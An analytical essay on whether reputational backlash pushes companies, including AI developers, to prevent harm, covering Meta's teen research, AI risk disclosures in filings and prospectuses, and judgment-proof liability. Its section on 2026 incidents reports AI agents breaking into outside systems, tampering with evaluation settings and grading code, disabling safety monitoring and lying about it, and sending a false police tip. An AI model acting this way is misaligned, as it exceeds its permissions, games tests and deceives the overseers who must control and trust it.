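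One of Power's own examples suggests the opposite. In 1995 Shell planned to dispose of the Brent Spar, an old oil-storage buoy, at sea. Drivers boycotted its petrol stations, particularly in Germany, and Shell gave up the plan. But calculations had shown that disposal at sea would harm the environment least, and Power says Shell's mistake was failing to explain this to the public. If the calculations were right, better public relations would have been good for the environment.

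### Meta's research on its users

Court documents about Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, provide more direct evidence. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health, especially girls'. Thousands of lawsuits followed, and the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained many of Meta's internal documents.

The school districts described some of these in a November 2025 brief, *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment*. According to their allegations, as reported by Insurance Journal, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on Project Mercury, a study of what happens when people stop using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves with others less. Meta then ended the project and published nothing. Internally, it attributed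 the results to the "existing media narrative" about the company, although a staff researcher insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. The districts also allege that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. Participants know they have given up Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and report that they do. Legal Reader quotes Stone as saying that the study began with a pilot to see whether researchers could overcome this effect, and that they could not. This is a real weakness in such experiments and could explain why Meta stopped this one, but not why it kept the results to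 itself, since researchers can publish a flawed study and describe the flaw.

The documents about Meta's lawyers are harder to explain away. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia described four internal documents from November 2022 to July 2023 in her *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. In two, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of their work showing that Meta knew how developmentally vulnerable teenagers are, because government investigators could use those parts. A third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits. The fourth recounted legal advice about a presentation to executives on the harmful content that teenagers see.

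American courts normally let a client keep a lawyer's advice secret, but not if the client sought it to further a crime or fraud. Williams applied this exception and ordered Meta to hand over the documents. She found only probable cause, and said she was not deciding whether Meta had acted on the advice in order to commit misconduct. Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. It also said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

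Other judges have been more sympathetic to Meta. In January a federal judge in California refused to apply the exception to certain documents about Meta's research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In May a magistrate judge refused to apply it to messages in which in-house lawyers had urged an employee to change a slide deck (Daily Journal, 2026, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta, notes that the District of Columbia's appeal court let Williams's order stand in July, but only because it found no "clear and indisputable error".

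The judges disagreed about whether the advice was secret. There is much less doubt that lawyers pressed researchers to change their work, because Meta did not dispute the content of the four documents. It is unclear how much the researchers changed.

### What the 2026 trials decided

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and Meta appealed in July.

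In August, four states' claims against Meta went to trial in Oakland, California. The states planned to call Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, to testify that the company's in-house lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. The judge declined to bar this testimony outright, the Daily Journal reported. But Meta settled about a week after the trial began, before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified.

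Meta agreed to pay 47 states and several territories up to about $17 billion over ten years, without admitting wrongdoing. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that $12 billion is guaranteed and the rest depends on whether Meta's rivals accept similar terms. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes Meta must make for users under 18, including a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6am, both of which only a parent can lift. The settlement also bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features.

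In October, Meta settled with two more teenagers around the start of another trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). The same month, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users, but that case was about privacy and hate speech. Meta has said it will appeal.

None of these outcomes established whether Meta buried its research, but they give some idea of the financial cost. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, put Meta's 2025 revenue at 201 billion dollars. If Meta pays the guaranteed 12 billion in equal annual instalments, each will equal about two days of that revenue. The time limits may cost it more, because it earns money from the hours people spend on its platforms.

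### Why a company might prefer not to know

When the District of Columbia's attorney general announced the settlement, he said that Meta had called its products safe "when its own internal research confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful", News From The States reported. Unfortunately, other companies can learn from this to avoid researching whether their products cause harm, since he could not have cited Meta's research if the company had never done it.

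Suppose a company suspects that its best-selling product is harming some users. If the product is harmful and the company never investigates, there is a 20% chance that outsiders will prove the harm, which would cost the company $100 million. The expected cost of not investigating a harmful product is therefore $20 million.

If the company runs a study and confirms the harm, it can disclose the result and fix the product, at a cost of 50 million in lost sales and bad publicity. Or it can hide the study. But an employee may leak the study or a court may demand it, so the chance of exposure rises to 40%. The loss if exposed rises to 300 million, because jurors will learn that the company knew. Hiding the study therefore has an expected cost of 120 million.

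A company that already has the study should disclose it and fix the product, so in that situation the fear of exposure works as its defenders hope. But managers who anticipate this would not commission the study even if it were free, because not knowing costs only 20 million. Free information normally cannot make a decision-maker worse off, since she can ignore it, but here it can because other people may find out that she had it.

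Some evidence suggests that ignorance protects companies. Insurance Journal notes that the school districts' allegations against the other social media platforms are mostly less detailed than those against Meta. That may be because the other companies behaved better, or because the lawyers put more work into the case against Meta. The protection is also incomplete, since the Los Angeles jury found YouTube negligent as well. American courts can hold a manufacturer liable for dangers it should have known about, so a company gains less by not looking for them.

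The third document Williams described is the best evidence that the incentive affects real decisions, because in it the researchers themselves linked the blocking of research to the risk of lawsuits. But it comes from one company that was already being sued, and nobody can count the studies that companies decided not to run.

### When fear of exposure leads to openness

Fear of exposure has also led companies to recall products, invite auditors and report their own failures. In 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after somebody put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol. Its maker, Johnson & Johnson, recalled about 31 million bottles at a cost of over $100 million, although the company had not done the tampering.

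Johnson & Johnson seems to have been much less open about its talcum powder than about Tylenol. Reuters reported in 2018 that tests between 1971 and the early 2000s had sometimes found small amounts of asbestos in the company's talc, and that the company had not told regulators. The company denies that its talc contained asbestos or caused cancer. If Reuters was right, the contrast fits the pattern of earlier cases. The Tylenol victims were customers who died within hours of taking a famous product, whereas cancers caused by asbestos usually take decades to appear and are hard to trace to one product.

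Small changes to the invented example show what leads a company to prevent harm or to protect its reputation instead. The cheapest choice in each row is in bold.

| Expected cost to the company, $ million (invented figures) | Never study | Study, disclose and fix | Study and hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | **20** | 50 | 120 |
| Outsiders have a 70% chance of proving the harm in any case | 70 | **50** | 210 |
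| Courts punish not looking as heavily as hiding | 60 | **50** | 120 |
| The fix costs only 10 million | 20 | **10** | 120 |
| Any penalty is 15 years away, discounted at 10% a year | **5** | 50 | 29 |

A company benefits from openness when outsiders are likely to find the harm anyway, when courts penalise companies for not looking, or when the remedy is cheap. The remedy is rarely cheap if the harm comes from whatever makes the product profitable. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company put profit before safety and designed its products around how long people used them. In the last row, even a company that already has the study would hide it. DuPont's managers were in roughly this position with PFOA in 1984.

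A regulator can also make disclosure cheaper, as the Environmental Protection Agency did in 1991 by offering reduced penalties. But if a similar offer halved the cost of disclosure in the original example to $25 million, never doing the study would still be cheaper at $20 million. Such an offer can bring out existing studies without giving companies a reason to start new ones. Stronger whistleblower protection has a similar limit, because it raises the cost of hiding a study but not of never doing one.

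A company that expects a leak has another reason to publish first, because it can then explain the weaknesses of its research before anyone accuses it of a cover-up. Stone's point about people expecting to feel better without Facebook would have been more persuasive in a paper in 2020 than in reply to a lawsuit in 2025. Some AI companies now publish reports of incidents involving their own models, though sometimes months late.

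After the *Wall Street Journal*'s reports, Meta seems to have acted both to reduce harm and to protect its reputation. It introduced separate accounts for teenagers, with stronger privacy and limits on content. Ortutay and Chan report that some child-safety experts and former employees dismiss these accounts as window dressing. Within about a year of the *Journal*'s reports, Meta's lawyers were also advising researchers to cut findings from their work.

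The settlement gives an independent auditor access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal documents, so Meta has less control over who sees evidence of harm. But Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute, quoted by Bansal and Hendrix, says the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, state officials would learn more about harm to teenagers on Instagram, but parents and outside researchers would still depend on what Meta chose to publish.

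## How AI companies record harm to the public in filings and incident reports

No law required Meta to publish its research on its users, but US securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. They must also warn of anything that could seriously reduce the value of their shares. Lawyers call these warnings risk factors, and investors can sue over misleading ones.

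Apart from the risk factors in their financial filings, AI companies have few duties to tell the public what harm their products might do. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) points out that under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to regulators but not to the public. Risk factors are therefore some of the best evidence of which harms these companies take seriously, but they cover harm to the public only where it could cost the company money.

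### Why a risk factor ends in a loss to the company

The SEC requires companies to disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company. A manager makes a similar calculation when estimating expected backlash.

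Suppose a company worth 10 billion dollars caused the slow, diffuse illness in the earlier invented example. The illness cost the public 100 million dollars, but the expected cost of the backlash to the company was only 0.9 million, less than a hundredth of 1% of its value. No reasonable investor would care, so the company could lawfully say nothing. If it did mention the illness, it would have to explain why it mattered to investors, so it would cite lawsuits, clean-up costs and a damaged reputation.

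Shareholders also can't lose more than they paid for their shares. They lose the same amount whether an accident only bankrupts the company or also kills a million people.

Supporters of this rule, known as financial materiality, argue that serious harm to others eventually costs the company money. Supporters of impact materiality want companies to disclose their effects on people whether or not those effects cost the company money. The EU's sustainability reporting standards require both, but none of their ten topics is specifically about AI.

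Companies also have a reason to warn investors of too many risks, because an investor who was warned of a risk can't easily claim to have been misled about it. National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting of risk factors "inherently defensive". Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that, after the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to disclose the risk of being hacked regardless of how exposed they were, and their warnings became worse at predicting which of them would suffer a breach.

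### What large companies disclose about AI

According to The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, 72% of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, disclosed AI as a material risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. A later release, PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), put the 2025 figure at 83%.

Reputation was the most common concern, cited by 38% of companies, but few of the reasons they gave involved harm to the public. Forty-five companies worried that disappointing AI projects could damage their reputation, and 42 worried that AI mistakes in dealing with customers could do so. Twenty-four cited mishandling private data, the only one of these three reasons that could easily involve people who have no dealings with the company.

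Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports and found that the share of companies mentioning AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. They then read what 50 companies wrote about AI in those sections. The ten largest technology companies wrote an average of 17 sentences about legal risks from AI, 11 about competition, 8 about harm to society and 2 about reputation. The other companies wrote less, but in much the same proportions. Reputation can rank last here and first in the Conference Board's count because many companies mention it but few write much about it.

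Even the count of eight sentences about harm to society overstates companies' concern for the public, because that category includes hackers using AI to attack the companies themselves. None of the 50 companies mentioned damage to the environment, people losing their jobs to AI, dangerous capabilities, or the pollution of public information with AI-generated content. The technology companies often attributed harm to other people's misuse and rarely acknowledged their own part.

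To check whether the harms missing from filings had happened, Allmendinger and colleagues collected reports of AI incidents since 2016 and compared them with the filings of the companies that had provided or used the AI. They sorted the incidents and the risk factors into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they could see what the company had disclosed both before and after.

In half of these cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to social systems, such as damage to public information or democracy. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that type of risk. The same month,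 changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet had not warned investors about that type of risk and did not mention it in its next filing.

The overall figure of one half is probably too high for today's companies, since many of the incidents happened when few companies mentioned AI in their filings. But the test was also lenient, because any sentence about the right type of risk counted as a match, and almost half of the valid matches were general remarks about the company's AI as a whole. Even when Allmendinger and colleagues counted the disclosure of any AI harm, 26% of incidents had no match. The gap between 67% and 2% is too large for sorting errors to explain, and it fits the earlier evidence that diffuse harms cost companies little.

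After an incident, companies revised their warnings to reflect what had happened in only 1% of cases, and they reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. They may even benefit from vague warnings. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study that found share prices reacted less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have expected trouble and paid less for the shares beforehand. Either way, the company loses less when the harm occurs, although the warning has not made the public any safer.

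Disclosure to investors can make people safer. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But those records report harm that has already happened, whereas the risk factors in a filing mostly describe losses the company might suffer.

### From extinction to the share price

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). On the cover of its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 10 November, the company proposed selling 825 million shares at 70 to 78 dollars each, or about 58 to 64 billion dollars in total. The prospectus, which describes the company to possible buyers of its shares, has 335 pages, and 93 of them list risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

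Anthropic's most serious warning is that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern it attributes to people inside and outside the company. In the same passage, quoted by ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic adds that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic presents these scenarios, like the others in this part of the prospectus, as threats to "our reputation and brand, business, financial condition, and results of operations", the same consequences it lists for losing a big customer.

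In a second passage, Anthropic warns about its own use of Claude, which writes a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly does its research, including safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the warning that a misbehaving model could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models", or operate outside the company's controls. The passage describes consequences only for Anthropic's own work, although a model outside the company's controls could hurt anyone.

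A third passage concerns Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a risk to the department's supply chain. Anthropic warns that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" no matter how the lawsuit over the designation ends, and that customers may delay purchases, cancel them or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

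The reputational risk here comes from trying to prevent harm. An investor has good reason to know about it, since lost sales reduce profits whatever the cause. But a manager who used a list of such risks to decide what to avoid would treat both the refusal and a harmful product as hazards.

Anthropic also lists its safety policy among the risks. In its first amendment, on 2 November, the company added that it might "imminently" reach a threshold in that policy, which it defines as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, explains that this means its AI may soon speed up its own research enough to trigger extra safety rules. The acceleration might endanger the public, but investors could also lose money if the rules slowed the company down.

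Anthropic warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cause too much damage for any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) adds that the company has promised to cover certain losses for others without a cap, and that its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

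Chakravorti notes that Anthropic tells investors its public statements about the dangers of AI are themselves a risk, because they "may be used against us in litigation". A written warning can help a future victim show that the company knew of the danger, and a company might avoid studying its products for the same reason. But leaving the danger out of a prospectus invites lawsuits from shareholders. Anthropic faces legal risk either way, and it chose to disclose these large dangers. When a danger is too small or too diffuse to affect investors, a company still has a legal reason to stay silent, without the risk of shareholder lawsuits to push it towards disclosure.

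### What the critics want from a prospectus

Nolan reports that, besides describing threats to Anthropic's business, the prospectus warns that authoritarian governments could use AI to build surveillance states, and says that the company will work with free societies to counter this. According to the cover, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests with its stated public purpose and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". That group includes people who have never dealt with Anthropic. But the cover doesn't give a rule for how much weight these people's interests get, and Chakravorti says that the company's disclosures about how it has served them describe "effort rather than results".

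Chakravorti mainly criticizes Anthropic for using 69,800 words to explain what AI could cost its shareholders without counting the harm its products could do to everyone else. For comparison, he offers a public register of AI harms that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. Each of its 103 entries draws on sources such as investigations, court cases and news reports, and the register lists who was harmed and whether a remedy is ready. Anthropic's prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions professionals losing their skills. Chakravorti wants the company to publish a second document about such harms, called a "Public Risk Statement".

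The comparison is a little unfair, because the register covers the whole industry. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial also showed that the evidence that professionals lose their skills is weaker than Chakravorti implies. But his argument does not depend on any one omission. The prospectus does mention catastrophe, job losses and rogue AI agents, and he objects that it presents even these only as risks to Anthropic.

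Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes almost the opposite complaint in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He argues that the company plays down the danger, and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal business. He notes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The wording supports him, since Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company but does not say in that passage whether it shares them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

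Anthropic may be more willing to pay for safety than the prospectus suggests. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, reported on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI. Delays cost money, but checks that also applied to its rivals would make future delays less costly, so the request fits both concern for the public and commercial interest.

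Anthropic's prospectus is defensible because a prospectus exists to help people decide whether to buy shares. Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted by CBS News, notes that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Anthropic followed the rules and described catastrophe in more detail than they clearly required. But because a prospectus is written for investors, a harm's absence from it does not show that the harm is small.

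### Grok's "Spicy" mode

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, filed a prospectus on 20 May (SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)). One of its risk factors, quoted in a Hacker News thread started by newsomix9xl (2026), concerns the chatbot Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode. SpaceX says they give users more flexibility and control.

It then lists the heightened risks of these modes, beginning with "reputational harm" and continuing with explicit content, misinformation and "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". The passage goes on to mention lawsuits, regulators, "user or advertiser backlash" and limits on selling the features in some countries. A woman who finds a fake sexual image of herself online may never have used Grok, and her injury matters in this passage because of how regulators, users and advertisers might respond.

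SpaceX could remove much of this risk by withdrawing the two modes, whereas Anthropic could not remove the risk of rogue AI with a similar product change. Securities law requires SpaceX only to disclose the risk to investors, who may well decide that the extra users justify it.

OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares by September, when Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the two companies' lawyers would word a warning about the end of civilisation. OpenAI had not yet published a prospectus. Its reports on its own accidents are a better guide to how it treats harm to outsiders.

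### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, repeatedly got into computers they were not supposed to access. Readers can compare the harm from these incidents with the reaction to them and with what the companies then changed.

| | OpenAI: Hugging Face | OpenAI: Medicare portal | Anthropic: unintended actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July | June | False police tip in July, report in October |
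| Harm to outsiders | Break-in at another company | Breach of a government data portal, with minor direct effects | Minimal, according to Anthropic |
| Publicity | OpenAI disclosed it the same month | Government learned of it in September | Police criticised a two-month delay |
| Legal reaction | California sued in November | Government began planning tougher rules | No known lawsuit over the tip |
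| Commercial effect | Cannot be isolated | Cannot be isolated | Cannot be isolated |
| Change in practice | Pause in some training, then tighter controls | None that can be separated from the wider changes | No live internet in internal evaluations |

The largest incident happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the independent evaluator METR (2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI disclosed the break-in that month, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, and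 called it a "warning shot".

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). The pause came after the bad publicity, so OpenAI could have been protecting its reputation. But OpenAI had also been harmed. By its own account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents ran commands on its research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Any company would want to stop that, even if no outsider ever heard about it.

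In a second pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Unlike the public relations campaign in the kitchen-fire example, these measures change how the company builds its models rather than how it describes them.

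The September failure was much smaller than the break-in at Hugging Face, yet OpenAI's response was at least as strong. Concern for the public could explain this, but so could self-interest. After July, OpenAI knew how much trouble an escaped agent could cause the company, and a manager who cared only about headlines would also have wanted to prevent another escape.

The legal threat was also growing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic that summer and confirmed in mid-October that it had sent them subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The suit came after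 the new controls, so it cannot have caused them, though OpenAI may have anticipated a suit like it.

### Incidents that outsiders had not noticed

The Medicare case is a better test of what a company does when outsiders have not noticed a harm. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

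The three-month delay has two possible explanations. OpenAI may have known in June and said nothing, as a company worried only about backlash would if nobody else had seen the harm. Or it may not have known what its own agent had done, which would be less cynical but about as worrying, because a company cannot count a harm it has not noticed. The delay alone does not show which is right.

OpenAI has since published many incidents that outsiders might never have discovered. *Fortune* reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that by 16 October the company had described 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most from May or June. Four days later it described two more, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their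 own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

These reports are some of the best evidence that AI companies do not always act only to minimise bad press, because a company with only that aim would have kept most of this to itself. But OpenAI may have published the cases because it expected them to come out anyway, since investigators were already asking for documents about safety incidents and employees were talking to reporters. OpenAI also published the reports months after most of the incidents, which delayed the warning to other companies using similar agents.

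### A false tip to the police

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

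One of the least harmful cases drew particular attention. On 18 July, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Even so, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *The Business Times*. The incident probably harmed the company's reputation more than it added to the city's workload, because an AI lying to murder detectives is highly newsworthy.

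The incident was still a useful warning. If detectives had believed the tip, they might have wasted weeks or questioned an innocent person, and the same weakness in a more capable model could cause much more damage. Publicity out of proportion to the harm can therefore benefit the public when the incident was a near miss. Cutting off internet access for every internal evaluation was a broad response to one message that landed in a spam folder, but it makes more sense as a precaution against the next incident.

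Reputation may explain part of that response, but Anthropic also had a strong legal motive. It filed its prospectus 17 days after the report and was about to ask the public for some 60 billion dollars. If it hadn't disclosed the incidents it knew about, investors could have sued when they learned of them later. In the prospectus, Anthropic also concedes that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News. That is more candid than the purely hypothetical warnings Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues often found.

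### Whether the incidents cost the companies any business

It is hard to find any commercial effect of these incidents. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters, to 17.0 billion dollars, but the third quarter ended before the company's October report. OpenAI took in about 10 billion dollars in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). In December, *Fortune*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had then stayed at about 50 billion dollars for two months, but OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

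Either a backlash or better models from competitors could have caused that plateau. OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The reported problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Customers don't want to buy an agent that deceives them, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back even if it gave no thought to anyone else.

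Employees' concerns make it even harder to tell whether a company is protecting its reputation or the public. Semafor reported that an Anthropic researcher had quit in early September, warning that AI labs were "gambling with our lives". In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Skilled researchers are expensive to replace, so a company that wants to keep them has to take their fears for the public seriously. A company that pauses training partly for that reason is protecting its reputation with staff who are acting out of concern for people the company does not depend on.

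Researchers could not use share prices to settle the question either, because neither company's shares were listed when these incidents became public. A Nasdaq listing lets researchers measure how investors react to Anthropic's later incidents, but that reaction may understate the harm if investors have already read 93 pages of warnings.

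## Why reputation cannot register the full cost of an AI catastrophe

The incidents of 2026 did little damage to outsiders, and OpenAI or Anthropic could easily have paid for all of it. A catastrophe could kill huge numbers of people or cost more than the responsible company is worth. Expected backlash is a poor guide to harm on that scale, even if people notice the harm at once, know who caused it and are fully able to punish the company.

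### The most a company can lose

Suppose a company worth 1 trillion dollars has a 1% chance of causing 20 trillion dollars of harm, and a precaution costing 50 billion would reduce that chance to 0.5%. The precaution would reduce the expected harm by 100 billion dollars, twice its cost. But the company cannot lose more than the trillion it is worth, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by only 5 billion. After paying for the precaution, the company would be 45 billion worse off in expectation.

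In the formula for expected backlash, this example sets the chances of notice, tracing and reaction to 1 and ignores discounting. The only problem is L, the company's loss, which has a ceiling:

**L = the cost of the full reaction or the value of the company, whichever is smaller**

The table applies the same precaution to harms of different sizes. It assumes that the company loses as much from backlash as the public loses from the harm, up to the company's total value.

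| Harm (invented figures) | Expected harm prevented | Expected loss the company avoids | Share of the benefit that the company counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $5 billion | 100% |
| $20 trillion | $100 billion | $5 billion | 5% |
| $200 trillion | $1,000 billion | $5 billion | 0.5% |

Harm above 1 trillion dollars adds nothing to the company's score. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company were worth at least 10 trillion dollars. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about 1.76 trillion dollars at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026 and closer to 1 trillion soon afterwards.

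Economists call people and companies judgment-proof if they cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it has only the $100 million to lose.

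In Shavell's model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the chance of an accident given that much care, ℓ is the harm and y is what the injurer owns. The public and a company that cares only about its average losses want to minimise different sums:

**Public: x + p(x) × ℓ**

**Company: x + p(x) × y**

The public benefits from another dollar spent on care as long as it reduces expected harm by more than a dollar. The company stops sooner because y is smaller than ℓ, and if y is small enough, the company takes no care at all. The problem is milder if courts apply a negligence rule, under which a company that takes proper care owes nothing. The precaution in the example would then save the company its whole expected loss of 10 billion dollars instead of half of it, which is still less than the 50 billion the precaution would cost.

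Shavell wrote about legal liability, but a company's value also limits how much it can lose through reputation. When customers leave and lenders charge more interest, the company loses part of the same trillion dollars that would pay damages. Lost reputation has cost companies that cheated their investors several times as much as the legal penalties, but if damages alone would bankrupt a company, lost reputation can't add to its losses.

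Insurance could in principle raise the ceiling, but Shavell showed that a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. In the example, 95% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the company would not otherwise bear. Such cover may not exist anyway, as Anthropic concedes in its prospectus.

How soon the ceiling matters depends on the company. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) argues that start-ups selling AI legal services may have too little money to pay damages even for ordinary mistakes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether the leading AI developers could pay 20 billion dollars, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. The technology giants could, but some start-ups might not be able to. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, used to think inability to pay was the industry's main problem, but he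 changed his mind. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep 20 or even 80 billion dollars in cash.

Trout's conclusion is persuasive for an accident costing $20 billion, and more so now that Anthropic's valuation exceeds the $60 billion he used. But no AI company could pay for an accident costing $20 trillion, a thousand times as much.

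Trout also objects that Shavell's model leaves out future profits. The trillion dollars in the example already includes them, because a share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn. A founder who privately expects the company to be worth 10 trillion dollars would break even on the precaution, but someone that optimistic may also put the chance of a catastrophe well below 1%. The company may even stand to lose less than its full value, since a government that considers it vital to the economy or defence might rescue it.

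### Backlash that comes too late or not at all

Backlash normally gives a company the chance to correct a mistake. If its appliances start fires, customers complain, the company recalls the appliances, and the recall prevents more fires. A manager who badly underestimated the risk will still learn about it in time to prevent most of the harm.

Some AI harms could not be corrected afterward. A developer cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) once thousands of people have downloaded them, and nobody can recall an engineered virus once it is released. In such cases, fear of backlash can help only if managers judge the risk correctly beforehand.

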